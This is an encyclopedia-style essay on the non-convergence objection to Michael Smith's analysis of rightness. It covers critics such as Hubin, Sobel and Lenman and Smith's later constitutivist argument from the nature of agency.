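# The non-convergence objection to Michael Smith's analysis of rightness

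## Smith's analysis of rightness and the role of convergence in it

The philosopher Michael Smith proposed in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that an act is right if, roughly, we would want ourselves to do it were we fully rational. He also held that all fully rational agents would want the same. The non-convergence objection is that agents who knew every relevant fact and reasoned without error might still want different things. Moral truth would then either vary from agent to agent or not exist. The dispute belongs to metaethics, which asks what moral judgements are and what, if anything, could make them true.

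### The moral problem

Smith's title refers to three claims that look true one at a time and seem unable to be true together. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates them, in substance, like this:

1. A judgement such as "it is right that I keep this promise" expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. Anyone who judges an act right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
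3. Motivation takes a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are separate states of mind.

The first two claims together imply that moral beliefs bring matching desires with them. The third, which Smith takes from David Hume, seems to rule that out, because it holds that what people believe about the world is distinct from what they want to do about it. Most philosophers have responded by rejecting one of the claims. A. J. Ayer denied that moral judgements express beliefs, Philippa Foot denied that they necessarily motivate, and John McDowell rejected Hume's account of motivation. Smith wanted to keep all three claims.

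Smith uses "objective" in a strong sense, to mean that the circumstances alone determine whether an act is right. If two people in the same circumstances act alike, then both act rightly or both act wrongly. On Gilbert Harman's view, rightness is not objective in this sense, because a person's obligations depend on intentions to cooperate that he shares with whoever is judging him, so whether he acts rightly can change with the judge.

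Philosophers call the second claim moral internalism. Smith weakens it because people who are depressed or weak-willed may judge an act right without being motivated to do it. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) quotes his considered version from the book, on which someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or "practically irrational".

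### From rightness to rational desire

Smith's solution starts by distinguishing two senses of the word "reason". A motivating reason is the desire and belief that cause an action, while a normative reason is a consideration that justifies it. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith (2004) gives the example of a cat who meows at the door because she wants food. She has a motivating reason but lacks the sophistication to have a normative one.

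The analysis of rightness then goes by way of normative reasons. If it is right to do something in certain circumstances, Smith holds, there is a normative reason to do it. This is moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements give every agent reasons, whatever that agent happens to desire. Next he analyses normative reasons themselves: we have a normative reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. That covers far more than morality (there are reasons to see a dentist), so he narrows it by subject matter. In the book he marked out the subject matter of morality only vaguely. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, mentions desires that people flourish and desires that they receive equal concern and respect. Put together:

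> An act is right in given circumstances if and only if it is of the appropriate substantive kind and we would want ourselves to do it in those circumstances if we were fully rational.

On Smith's analysis, moral judgements are beliefs, because they concern what fully rational versions of us would want. They also connect with motivation. Suppose someone believes that she would want to visit a sick friend if her desires were fully informed and coherent, but she does not want to. She lacks a desire that she believes a more coherent version of herself would have, and Smith counts this as a form of irrationality. A rational person who judges an act right will therefore want to do it, even though belief and desire remain separate states.

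Strandberg doubts that Smith has found the right kind of coherence. If someone is mistaken about what her ideal self would want, and acquires the desire she wrongly believes it would have, her desires fit her belief better but may fit one another worse. This difficulty is about motivation, whereas the non-convergence objection is about the facts that moral beliefs are supposed to describe.

### What full rationality involves

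Smith adapts his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams, who held that a person's reasons depend on what she would want after deliberating soundly from the desires she already has. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all relevant true beliefs, and deliberates correctly. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) gives the example of someone who leaves a building when the fire alarm goes off, though nothing is burning. She uses her information well, but she is not fully rational in Smith's sense because she has a false belief.

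Correct deliberation includes working out means to ends and vividly imagining the options. If one wants an entertaining evening, for example, it also includes deciding what would make for one. Smith adds that depression and similar disturbances must not interfere. More importantly, he adds systematic justification, which means revising one's desires until they form the most coherent and unified set. He models this on John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a thinker adjusts general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. Smith holds that systematic justification is the main way deliberation creates and destroys intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake.

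Although Hubin is a critic of Smith, *Converging on values* (1999) offers a sympathetic illustration of Smith's analysis. Two people want their friends to flourish but have no such desire about strangers. When they try to unify their desires, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so they end up wanting everyone to flourish.

It isn't obvious why a more unified set of desires should be better justified. Hubin imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines, and asks what error he would correct by switching to all the berries and no citrus. Smith can't reply that correct deliberation is whatever leads to the correct desires, or count beliefs about what is valuable among the "relevant true beliefs". Both moves would be circular, because he is trying to explain value in terms of rational desire.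 They would also make it far too easy to show that rational agents agree.

Smith treats the fully rational self as an adviser to the actual self. He rejects the "example model", on which you should do what your fully rational self would do in your place, using an example about squash. Suppose you have just suffered a humiliating defeat and badly want to hit your opponent in the face with your racket. Your fully rational self would be calm, and would walk over and shake hands. If you tried that, you would hit him. Knowing the state you are in, your fully rational self would want you to leave the court.

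Strandberg has a reservation about cases where you are able to shake hands without violence but very probably won't manage it. The adviser still tells you to go home, yet shaking hands seems to be the desirable thing to do. Whether or not this reservation is sound, Smith holds that the advice must be the same for every agent in the same circumstances.

### The convergence requirement and the convergence hypothesis

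The account of deliberation does not guarantee that everyone's ideal adviser would have the same desires. Williams could accept this, but Smith could not. Smith made two claims about convergence, and a philosopher can accept either one and reject the other. The convergence requirement is the conceptual claim that there are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would come to share the relevant desires. The convergence hypothesis, as Hubin calls it, is the substantive claim that all possible fully rational agents would in fact come to share them.

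Smith acknowledges that his book's solution to the moral problem concerns concepts, and that a concept may apply to nothing. If fully rational agents would not converge, talk of right and wrong rests on a false presupposition, and we should accept an error theory, on which moral judgements claim to state facts but there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie defended such a theory. On Smith's reading, he and Mackie agree about what moral judgements mean but disagree about whether any argument could bring an arbitrary rational agent to acquire the relevant desires. Smith ended the book optimistic about convergence, but in 2024 he conceded that its case for convergence fails. Critics who reject the convergence requirement can instead accept relativism, on which there are reasons, but they depend on whose desires are in question.

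One of Smith's two arguments for the convergence requirement is that when two people argue over whether there is reason to do something, they take themselves to be discussing the same question. If reasons depended on each speaker's own idealised desires, "reason" would mean "reason for me" when I used it and "reason for you" when you did. My "yes" and your "no" could then both be true, because we would be answering different questions.

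Sobel replies that people who follow Williams can disagree about the same subject. If two friends argue about whether Anna has a reason to change jobs, both are asking what Anna would want after deliberating properly, and one of them may be wrong. Sobel grants that a view like Williams's probably can't make sense of reasons that apply to all rational agents as such. Moral reasons are the obvious candidates, so the argument has some force about morality but very little about reasons in general.

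Smith's other argument is that reasons resting on arbitrary desires would have no authority, because, as he wrote in 1997, "arbitrariness, as such, always undermines normativity". A person's actual desires are an accident. If what she would want on ideal reflection depended on the desires she started with, that would be an accident too, and Smith thinks an accident can't justify anything.

Smith had given a more vivid version in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). Foot had remarked that the people of Leningrad defended their city through the siege without worrying that their devotion to it was merely contingent. Why shouldn't devotion to justice be like that? Smith answers that a Leningrader can't sensibly disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin, since each loves the place he grew up in and neither makes a mistake. If caring about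 justice were like this, I could dislike a man who cared only for himself, much as I might dislike people who grin constantly, but I could not think that he had gone wrong.

Lenman (1999) argues against this in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, using the example of Romeo. Reason doesn't require Romeo to like girls at all, let alone Juliet, and pointing this out to him would not make him care any less. Sobel puts the objection as a dilemma. If Smith means that people are unable to take arbitrary desires seriously as a source of reasons, the many sincere followers of Hume prove him wrong. If he means that they are not justified in doing so, he is asserting what is in dispute.

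The replies seem right about reasons in general. A taste for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary, but it still gives me a reason to choose chocolate. The replies are less convincing about morality, where it is harder to give up the thought that the selfish man has made some kind of mistake, although Lenman would call him bad without judging his rationality. Smith noted in 2024 that the book had moved from a plausible claim about moral desirability to a claim about desirability in general. The narrower claim is enough for the non-convergence objection to matter, since the objection threatens moral truth.

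### What has to converge

Smith requires agreement among all possible fully rational agents, and it has to come from their rationality and not from a shared human nature. In the book's words, "Reason itself determines the content of our fully rational desires". Agreement among human beings would not be enough. In Smith's own example from 2024, everyone who actually exists wants one thing for its own sake, as much pleasure in the world as possible. But there could have been people who wanted only something else, and the moral facts would then have been different, so relativism would be back.

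The desires that must converge are desires about what to do oneself in given circumstances. In Sobel's example, you and I converge in Smith's sense if each of us wants the larger slice of cake for himself, even though our desires conflict. We don't converge if we both want you to have it, although we then want the same state of the world. Smith's book describes a parent on a beach who can save either his own drowning child or two strangers. "Save my child" picks out a different child for each parent, but every fully rational agent might want to save his own child in that position. Convergence also requires more than agreement about which reasons each person has. Followers of Williams could agree about all of those reasons and still have quite different desires.

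Smith accommodates matters of taste, which look like a counterexample to convergence, by counting a person's preferences as part of their circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, and imagines a reader who prefers wine. The reader has a reason to go to the local wine bar and Smith does not, and no amount of reflection seems likely to change either preference. But Smith can agree that if he preferred wine, the good wine at the bar would be a reason for him to go there too. Both of them can then share a single conditional desire to drink wine if one prefers wine and beer if one prefers beer.

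Smith counts some of an agent's desires, but not all, as part of the agent's circumstances. If every desire counted, rational agents could agree simply that each should get whatever he wants, which is the sort of view Smith meant to reject. He thinks, for example, that rational agents would not all agree that they would have reason to collect scalps if they found it fine and noble to do so.

Sobel uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals to specify which preferences must converge. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his preference about spinach is a taste. He wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be cruel, so his opposition to cruelty is an ideal. For full convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and they would have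 to share the same ideals.

Ideals extend well beyond morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about looking fashionable, and they need not think anyone else irrational for wanting otherwise. Sobel concludes that becoming fully rational would have to eliminate such personal ideals. That is a lot to expect from correcting people's beliefs and making their desires more coherent. Sobel adds that Smith could have asked for less by giving up full convergence and hoping only for agreement about right and wrong.

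## Imagined rational agents who never agree

The convergence hypothesis covers every possible fully rational agent, so a single exception would refute it. Hubin proposes two agents who seem to be an exception. One intrinsically wants other people to flourish, and the other intrinsically wants them to suffer and die. Hubin thinks they would still disagree however long and well they deliberated.

### Two agents with opposite desires

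Suppose first that both agents lose their false beliefs and gain all the relevant true ones. The well-wisher might discover that a charity she supports does harm, and the ill-wisher might discover that some disaster he hoped for would hurt nobody. Each would change plans but keep the same aim.

Hubin accepts that information can change our desires as well as our plans. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake might learn that they frighten his family, and try to lose the desire because he cares more about his family. Hubin also imagines a man who wants his own happiness, finds that this makes others think him selfish and distrust him, and weakens the desire to be happier. But in both cases the information matters because of something the person already wants. The ill-wisher, as Hubin describes him, wants nothing that would turn him towards kindness. If he also had some affection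 for people, an argument might appeal to that affection, but any agreement would then depend on his happening to have it.

Means-end reasoning would only make the ill-wisher better at causing suffering. Vivid imagination might make some cruel people relent, but Smith has come to interpret this condition as a demand for coherence between feeling and motivation. If imagining a state of affairs pleases someone because of what it is like in itself, he should be disposed to bring it about. The ill-wisher enjoys imagining suffering and tries to cause it, so he meets this demand. We could insist that anyone with such feelings must be emotionally disturbed, but without an independent test of disturbance, this would make kindness part of the definition of rationality.

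The remaining requirement is systematic justification. Smith wants a rational agent's desires to be suitably general as well as coherent and unified. A desire that all other people suffer is as general as a desire that they all flourish, and either could organise a whole life. Perhaps the ill-wisher is unprincipled in making an exception of himself, though Hubin doesn't discuss this. If the ill-wisher finds no relevant difference between himself and everyone else, he could restore consistency either by no longer wanting anyone to suffer or by wanting to suffer too, and the idea of unity gives no reason to prefer the first solution.

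The two agents may still agree about something more abstract. Sobel allows that perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, or to avoid mistakes. Agreement this general would not settle any moral question. He also warns that unless Smith says how specific the shared desires must be, Smith could answer every apparent disagreement by giving a vaguer description of what both sides want.

This doesn't prove that a fully rational ill-wisher is possible, because we can seem to imagine things that are impossible. Someone might think he could imagine a flawless mathematician who believed there was a largest prime number, but he would be wrong, because there is a proof that there isn't one. There might likewise be an argument that would change the ill-wisher's mind. But Smith's description of correct deliberation doesn't supply one, and until somebody does, the example gives good reason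 to doubt the hypothesis.

### How deliberation could create disagreement

Hubin's pair start out far apart, but he also argues that deliberation could separate people who start out close together. Suppose I want a slightly more steeply graduated income tax than you do. As we learn the facts and make our desires more coherent, I might come to want a radically egalitarian society while you come to want a laissez-faire one. Hubin calls the claim that deliberation could drive at least some conceivable agents apart in this way the "divergence hypothesis", and sees no reason to doubt it.

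Most desires about tax are for a means to something else, and full information might remove many of the differences between people's desires of this kind. Nor would it matter to Smith if two people diverged for a while and converged later. The tax example counts against him only if the final difference is between intrinsic desires, such as a desire for equality and a desire that people keep what they earn. It does seem possible that two people could begin with both of these desires, in slightly different proportions, and achieve coherence by giving up different ones.

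Hubin's remaining argument needs only one set of starting desires. He calls a second set an "admissible successor" to the first if an agent could move from the first to the second without rational error, by correcting and completing her beliefs and deliberating in Smith's way. His "underdetermination thesis" is that at least one set of desires has at least two admissible successors. He argues that many general desires could unify the same particular ones, just as many theories fit any finite set of observations. If so, two people with the same desires could both deliberate perfectly and end up wanting different things. There might then be no fact about what either one's ideal self would want, beyond what arbitrary features of their psychology determine.

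Hubin uses his fruit example only to ask why unity matters, but it can also illustrate this point. His eater wants strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. If he decides to want all the berries and no other fruit, he must start wanting blackberries and stop wanting oranges. If he decides to want all five fruits, he must start wanting blackberries and tangerines. Either way he must make two changes, because a single change would leave him with an exception, such as wanting every fruit except tangerines.

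Counting general principles to measure unity doesn't break the tie, because the count depends on the wording. Wanting all five seems more unified if we compare the single principle "eat fruit" with the two principles "eat berries" and "avoid citrus", but "eat berries and no other fruit" is also a single principle. We could instead prefer the change that least disturbs the eater's strongest desires. This does break the tie, but it gives different answers to eaters with different desires. Someone who loathes tangerines and only mildly likes oranges should choose the berries, while someone who loves oranges and only mildly dislikes tangerines should choose all five.

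A measure like that would help a follower of Bernard Williams, who needs a definite answer for each person, but Smith needs the same answer for everyone, whatever they want at the start. A measure of unity that ignored starting points would have to rank sets of desires by their structure alone, and it is hard to see how structure could favour a desire for universal flourishing over a desire for universal suffering.

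Smith could object that fruit is a matter of taste, which he treats as part of a person's circumstances. But the same pattern can arise with ideals. Someone might oppose killing dogs, cats and cows but not mind people killing hamsters or pigs. This person could protect only pets, by adding hamsters and dropping cows, or protect all five animals, by adding hamsters and pigs.

In his reply *In Defence of The Moral Problem*, first published in 1997, Smith (2004) notes that David Brink, David Copp and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord more or less agreed that his account of the fully rational agent needed more justification. He writes that their articles would have made *The Moral Problem* much better, but he questions how much their objections threaten its main argument.

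### Daleks and successful criminals

The agents in Lenman's best-known example are the Daleks, the alien villains of the British television series *Doctor Who*. They care most about conquering territory and exterminating as many non-Daleks as possible. They are also brilliant logicians and chess players who plan very ingeniously. In Lenman's view they are as rational as can be, which is why they are so dangerous.

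Daleks might be good at logic and chess but still not fully rational in Smith's sense, because their desires might be poorly unified. Against replies of this kind, Lenman argues that if rationality requires little more than consistency, it is very unlikely to rule out the Daleks, but if it requires much more, we have probably built some morality into it, and only people with a good upbringing may count as rational. Smith intended systematic justification to require more than consistency without having moral content, but Hubin's pair suggest that it doesn't add enough.

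Smith can't dismiss the Daleks as too fanciful to matter, because he wrote in 1989 that the search for moral reasons remains in place so long as we can imagine a rational creature to whom we can't justify our moral beliefs. Lenman himself thinks that our moral practice has little to do with creatures like the Daleks.

Smith (1999), in *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons*, replied that Lenman's criticisms fail and that the anti-rationalism behind them is implausible. He contrasts people driven by real or apparent reasons with people driven by arbitrary feelings. This contrast bears on Lenman's own view, since Lenman thinks we take our moral commitments seriously because we feel them so deeply. Whether it helps with the Daleks is less clear, because a Dalek could regard the fact that a creature is not a Dalek as a reason to kill it, and could apply that principle with perfect consistency.

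Lenman also considers what would follow if all rational agents came to want what the Daleks want. If all rational agents converge, some must end up with desires far from those they started with, and we could be among them. If reason did require everyone to want extermination, Smith would not have to call extermination right, because he restricts the word "right" to acts with a suitable subject matter. But on his analysis there would still be a normative reason to exterminate. Lenman thinks we would then stop caring about what reason requires, and he concludes that we probably don't care much about it now. This conclusion seems too strong, because we can care about reason partly because we expect it to support decency. Still, his example shows that convergence alone would not reassure us.

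Gilbert Harman's successful criminal is a much more realistic example. He belongs to a criminal organisation and sees no reason not to harm people outside it. Harman stipulates that this does not result from inattention, ignorance, weakness of will, bad reasoning or a failure to consider some argument.

Smith replied in his book that the criminal is intellectually arrogant. Almost everyone disagrees with the criminal about what fully rational people would want, and he can't explain why his opinion should count for more than theirs. He therefore fails to appreciate other people's arguments. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate. Smith's analysis requires unanimity, so one rational person who doesn't want to act morally is enough to put moral facts in doubt.

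A criminal need not be arrogant. He could listen carefully, admit that he is often wrong, claim no special insight into what rational people want, and still want to steal from outsiders. If Smith says that a modest person would share the majority's desires, he needs to explain why modesty requires it. Someone who condemned slavery when nearly everyone around him accepted it was not arrogant merely for disagreeing. In 2024 Smith conceded that he had failed to say what intellectual arrogance is without presupposing which desires ideal reasoners would share.

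### Ideals, and wanting to win

Harmless agents can also pose a problem for Smith. Sobel describes a person whose personal ideal is to dress fashionably. She is easier to accept as an example than the Daleks because many sensible people are like her. She doesn't think reason dictates her ideal. If all fully rational agents shared it, she would be mistaken about that, and a fully rational agent has no false beliefs. If they don't all share it, full convergence requires her to give it up. However, her case doesn't threaten agreement about cruelty.

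Another difficulty is what it means for two agents to want the same thing. Smith counts two people as agreeing if each wants the larger slice of cake for himself. Nathan Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, points out that when you and I each want to win a race, my desire is satisfied only if I win and yours only if you do, so we want incompatible events even though we describe our desires in the same words.

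Howard considers whether ideal agents might instead converge on the same events. Everyone could want Simone Biles to win the gold medal, for example, though only she would think of this as "my winning". Convergence of this kind is impartial, so it conflicts with Smith's view that a parent has a special reason to save his own child. Suppose two children are drowning, a parent of each is present, and there is only one life preserver. If each parent's reason shows which outcome is more desirable, then it is more desirable that the first child be saved and also more desirable that the second be saved, which is a contradiction. If the two outcomes are equally desirable, neither parent seems to have a special reason.

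Howard proposes to repair Smith's theory by treating aims as the things we evaluate. The aim I would express as "saving my child" is good without qualification, but only I can adopt it in that first-person form. You have a corresponding aim about your own child. We can therefore agree about what is valuable even when each of us has reason to reach for the same life preserver.

Hubin's counterexample holds whether or not we accept these unusual aims, because his two agents want different events and would describe what they want in different words.

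### Whether reasons need convergence

If fully rational agents can disagree, it matters whether Smith was right to make reasons depend on their agreement. In reply to Smith's two arguments for this requirement, Sobel showed that people can discuss what a particular person has reason to do, and that an arbitrary taste can still give someone a reason. Sobel also thinks the requirement has an absurd consequence. If there are no normative reasons without convergence, then a single possible rational agent who would never agree with the rest is enough to leave everyone without a reason to avoid pain, even the pain of a hand on a hot stove.

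Sobel suggests a weaker requirement that applies to each reason separately. I have a reason to do something if all rational agents would want to do it in my circumstances, whatever else they disagree about. Disagreement about justice would then not affect my reason to avoid pain. This is a clear improvement, but it would still be odd if one imaginary rational agent who didn't mind ignoring his own pain, even when he disliked it, were enough to remove everyone's reason to avoid it. Sobel rejects the weaker version too. He argues that to deny that my taste for chocolate ice cream is enough to give me a reason to choose it, Smith would have to say either that the chocolate doesn't benefit me more than vanilla or that I have no reason to prefer my own benefit.

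Lenman also challenges another argument of Smith's, specifically about morality. Smith argues that if one person calls an act right and another denies it, at least one of them has a false belief. We can fault a false belief from the rational point of view, so he concludes that we must expect rational people to converge. Lenman replies that, on an undemanding view of truth, a moral claim can be false even though the person who makes it has reasoned perfectly well. On a more demanding view, we can't assume that every disagreement is about something true or false, since people can also disagree in attitude. His example is two people arguing over whether a gallery should buy a Turner or a Pollock. They really disagree, even though Smith himself doesn't expect rational people to converge about art.

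This seems right about what disagreement requires, but people who argue about cruelty may not think their dispute is like the one over the gallery. Many of them probably think there is an answer that a good enough reasoner could find. If so, Smith has correctly described what they assume, even if the assumption is false.

### What follows if rational agents diverge

If fully rational agents would not converge and Smith's requirement is nevertheless correct, then error theory is true and nothing is right or wrong. Smith accepts this conditional. In 2024 he wrote that, given only the book's arguments, it was no surprise that some philosophers drew the error theorist's conclusion, and he cited Richard Joyce, who did so in 2001.

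Lenman argues that this outcome would discredit the convergence requirement itself. Borrowing an idea from Simon Blackburn, he says that if we became convinced that reason doesn't demand justice or forbid murder, we would go on punishing murderers and preferring just governments, because we care so much about these things. We might call the new practice "shmoralizing", but it would look exactly like moralizing. Lenman infers that the old practice never depended on convergence. An error theorist can answer that people often keep a useful practice after giving up a false belief that went with it, as we kept talking about sunrise after learning that the sun doesn't circle the earth.

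Hubin and Sobel would rather give up the requirement and accept relative reasons. Hubin thinks having no reasons at all would be a serious drawback when relative ones are available. His underdetermination thesis complicates this option, since some people might have no single ideal self whose desires could determine their reasons.

Relative reasons also create a problem for morality. The ill-wisher would have reason to make people suffer. If we kept the rest of Smith's analysis, we would have to say that what is right varies from agent to agent. Lenman avoids this by giving up the link between morality and reasons that apply to everyone. In *Othello*, Iago hates Othello and so has a reason to plot against him, but only a bad person would have that reason. We can condemn Iago without accusing him of bad reasoning. Similarly, a police officer who arrests a criminal must be able to justify the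 arrest to the courts and the public, even if no justification would persuade the criminal.

One can also reject Smith's analysis and remain a moral realist. Sarah McGrath has defended the possibility of moral realism without convergence. If something other than the desires of ideal agents makes cruelty wrong, then an agent could reason flawlessly from bad starting points and never discover that cruelty is wrong. On this view the ill-wisher would be missing a fact, and his existence would not threaten morality, although realists would still have to explain what moral facts are and how the rest of us know about them.

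Smith agrees such theories are available, but he thinks moral rationalists should reject them. For a rationalist, moral facts make it possible for everyone to get along by freely doing what they have reason to do, and facts hidden even from ideal reasoners couldn't play that role. This is a good argument if one already accepts moral rationalism, but someone who thinks Hubin's ill-wisher is possible could reasonably take it as an argument against moral rationalism.

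## Smith's evidence for convergence, from moral argument and from the nature of agency

Agents like Hubin's ill-wisher give good reason to doubt that all fully rational agents would want the same things, but a strong enough positive argument could outweigh that doubt. Smith has offered two such arguments, one in *The Moral Problem* from the history of moral argument, and one in papers since 2011 from what it is to be an agent.

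### The record of moral argument

Smith wrote in 1994 that people who argue about morality tend to end up agreeing. He thought the best explanation was that they were converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", truths we can discover by reflection alone. Sobel sets out Smith's further supporting points. Moral disputes attract attention, but people who use words like "cruel" and "courageous" in the same way already agree about a great deal. Argument helped to settle past disputes that once looked as hopeless as current ones. Where disputes continue, we can sometimes see that one side is reasoning badly.

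Smith needed agreement in desires as well as in moral beliefs. He explained in 2024 that he thought agreement in beliefs would lead to agreement in desires, because a rational person's desires follow her beliefs about what is desirable. He expected more and more people to reason well as religion lost influence and critical thinking improved.

Sobel replies that whether moral agreement is evidence for convergence depends on why people came to agree. Many of the arguments that produced consensus contained factual and logical mistakes. Some were addressed to people in no position to object, and some succeeded because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument. For example, almost everyone now condemns slavery, but to use this as evidence, we would need to know how much of the change came from good arguments and how much from wars, laws and economic interests.

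Shared moral vocabulary doesn't help Smith much either. If two people already call the same acts cruel, an argument between them may only reveal that they agreed all along. Sobel therefore asks for a series of cases in which radically different cultures converged, and did so for the right reasons. He thinks Smith relies instead on agreement within one extended community.

Smith endorsed Derek Parfit's view that belief in God held back moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics is still very young, which would explain why so much disagreement remains. But religion also weakens his evidence for convergence because, as Sobel points out, an overwhelming amount of past moral agreement relied on religious authority, and Smith can't count it as a product of good reasoning. He is left with the short record of non-religious ethics, and Parfit himself said only that we can't yet predict whether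 people will agree.

Even a long and excellent record of moral agreement would cover only human beings. Sobel remarks that if agreement among actual humans were enough, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters. David Enoch (2007) makes a related point with an analogy quoted in Dalsotto's *Moral Objectivity, Convergence, and Desires* (2018). Suppose we ask people to pick any rational number between 0 and 1, and they all pick the same one. Perhaps 0.5 appeals to them because it is simple, or human brains favour 0.7. But possible people differ in their brains and in their taste for simplicity, so it would be incredible if they all picked the same number without some further explanation. Similarly, humans' shared need for one another's help and tendency to feel sympathy might explain much of their moral agreement.

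Smith can reply to Enoch's analogy, because reasoning is not like picking a number. A proof can explain why all competent mathematicians agree, and Smith's a priori moral truths, if there are any, would explain moral convergence in the same way. But Smith infers that there are moral truths from the claim that ideal reasoners would converge, so he needs a separate reason to expect convergence.

### Shinger and Shcanlon

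In 2024 Smith conceded that the book doesn't supply one. He credits a 2010 paper by Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath with identifying the problem. Reflective equilibrium makes a person's moral beliefs fit together, but if she starts with bad premises she may end up with a coherent set of bad beliefs. So before we can predict what ideal reasoners would conclude, we have to say which premises deserve to be believed.

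Smith illustrates this with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent at philosophy, and each carefully considers the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who thinks we should produce as much good as possible, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who thinks we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Their desires differ along with their beliefs, and neither regards the other as an equally good judge of the question.

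If all ideal reasoners agree, at least one of these two reasoners must have gone wrong, but it's hard to say which. Smith can't give the obvious answer, that the better premises are those that lead to knowledge of what is really desirable, because he is trying to establish that anything is desirable by showing that ideal reasoners converge. For the same reason, he can't disqualify either reasoner for intellectual arrogance or for "group-think", the other fault he mentions in the book.

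Moral rationalism doesn't establish that ideal reasoners would converge. Even if they would know any moral facts there are, someone who doubts that they would agree can conclude that there are no moral facts.

Smith now calls the book's attempt to show that some things really are desirable "a failure". He still thinks that the conflict between his three original claims is the central problem of metaethics, that some version of moral rationalism solves it, and that what is desirable depends on what an ideal version of the agent would want. He no longer insists that philosophers who analyse moral concepts differently must misunderstand their own concepts, since ordinary moral thought may be more varied than he imagined. He now aims to show that anyone who understands the basic structure of the world, including the fact that it contains agents, could arrive at moral concepts of the kind he describes.

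### The argument from agency

Singer and Scanlon both start from moral beliefs they are confident about. Smith now wants an argument that starts from no moral beliefs. He begins with an idea from Descartes. Suppose you wonder whether you can know anything by reflection alone. You want an answer, you believe that thinking about the question may provide one, and so you think about it. You are acting on a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, so you are already an agent.

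Smith's next step draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson's observation that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) cites her examples of toasters and burglars. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar reliably steals things without getting caught. Pebbles have no such standard. The burglar example shows that "good" here is not a moral term.

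Smith thinks that what it is to be an agent sets the standard for being a good one, as with toasters and burglars. An agent is a being that can find out what the world is like and realise its desires in it, so a better agent does both better. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, defines an ideal agent as one who robustly has and exercises these capacities to the greatest possible degree. "Robustly" means that the agent's success doesn't depend on luck. She would still succeed, or very nearly succeed, if her circumstances or desires had been somewhat different. Smith's view is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms follow from what it is to be an agent.

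A follower of Hume can accept all of this and add that an ideal agent could have any intrinsic desires. Smith argues that this addition conflicts with robustness, and he starts with an agent's relation to her later self. Suppose a man of twenty wants to spend his whole life on a remote farm, whatever he may come to want later, and makes sure he can never leave. At forty he wants to leave and can't. He got what he wanted at twenty, but he damaged his later agency.

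We could imagine a luckier man whose desires at twenty and at forty happen to fit together. Smith replies that his success would be fragile, because in a very similar situation the desires would have clashed. An ideal agent must therefore want, for its own sake, to have the capacities of agency in the future, and must also want not to interfere with using them. (Smith makes an exception for uses that would themselves be interference.)

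In 2024, Smith appeals to self-control to answer the objection that the agent might lose these desires too, and so be just as fragile. Self-control is the capacity to get yourself to do what you believe you have most reason to do. Smith imagines an agent who pinches himself whenever his desires depart from his judgement, and the pain brings them back into line. Self-control can make up for an agent's lack of concern for his later self if that lack is a fault, as Smith proposes. On the Humean view, it need not be a mistake, so self-control has nothing to correct.

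Smith then applies the same reasoning to other people. They can deceive an agent or prevent her from getting what she wants, and when she is young she depends on them to develop her capacities. On the Humean view, she will be safe if other people's desires happen to fit with hers, if she is powerful enough to dominate them, or if she is cut off from them. But each of these conditions could easily have failed to hold. Smith argues that she would be much more secure among agents who all want everyone to have the capacities of agency and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. If one of these agents lost such a desire, self-control would again make up for it. Smith concludes that ideal agents live in the company of other ideal agents.

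### A narrower convergence

On this account, all possible ideal agents share two desires, because having them is part of what makes an agent ideal. Given Smith's analysis of reasons, everyone therefore has a reason to help others have the capacities of agency and a reason not to interfere with them. He takes these to be moral reasons because they don't depend on what a person happens to want. Help and non-interference are owed to every agent, including infants and many animals, but only agents who can understand the options of helping and interfering have these reasons.

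On Smith's view, everyone also has reason to do whatever else they want, and he no longer requires ideal agents to agree about these reasons. He writes in 2024 that he was wrong to insist that non-moral reasons can't be arbitrary, since ideal agents may choose to live very differently from one another. This removes some of Sobel's best objections. A person can keep her ideal of dressing fashionably, and she has a reason not to put her hand on a hot stove even if some possible agent wouldn't mind.

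The ill-wisher, by contrast, may still be fully rational by Smith's 1994 standard, since nothing in the new argument shows that he has false beliefs or that his desires lack unity. Under the new argument, he fails to be ideal because he wants to ruin other people's agency. Smith has therefore changed the standard of ideality, and whether this answers the non-convergence objection depends on whether the new standard is good.

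The agreement is also rather vague. Smith points out that causing someone extreme agony interferes with her agency and causing her barely noticeable pain does not, but there is no exact point between them where interference begins. Nor is there a formula for weighing helping against not interfering. In 2025 he says that the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one chooses is most similar to the mix in a world where everyone is ideal. Shinger and Shcanlon could both accept this and still disagree about whether to kill one person to save five.

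Even a philosopher who works within Smith's theory can disagree with him about how to weigh reasons. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, considers a person who wants to take a drug that will damage his rational capacities. Stopping him would interfere with his agency now but protect it later. Davis argues that when the reason not to interfere conflicts with the reason to protect, we should at least presume against interfering, whereas Smith thinks either reason can outweigh the other, depending on the case.

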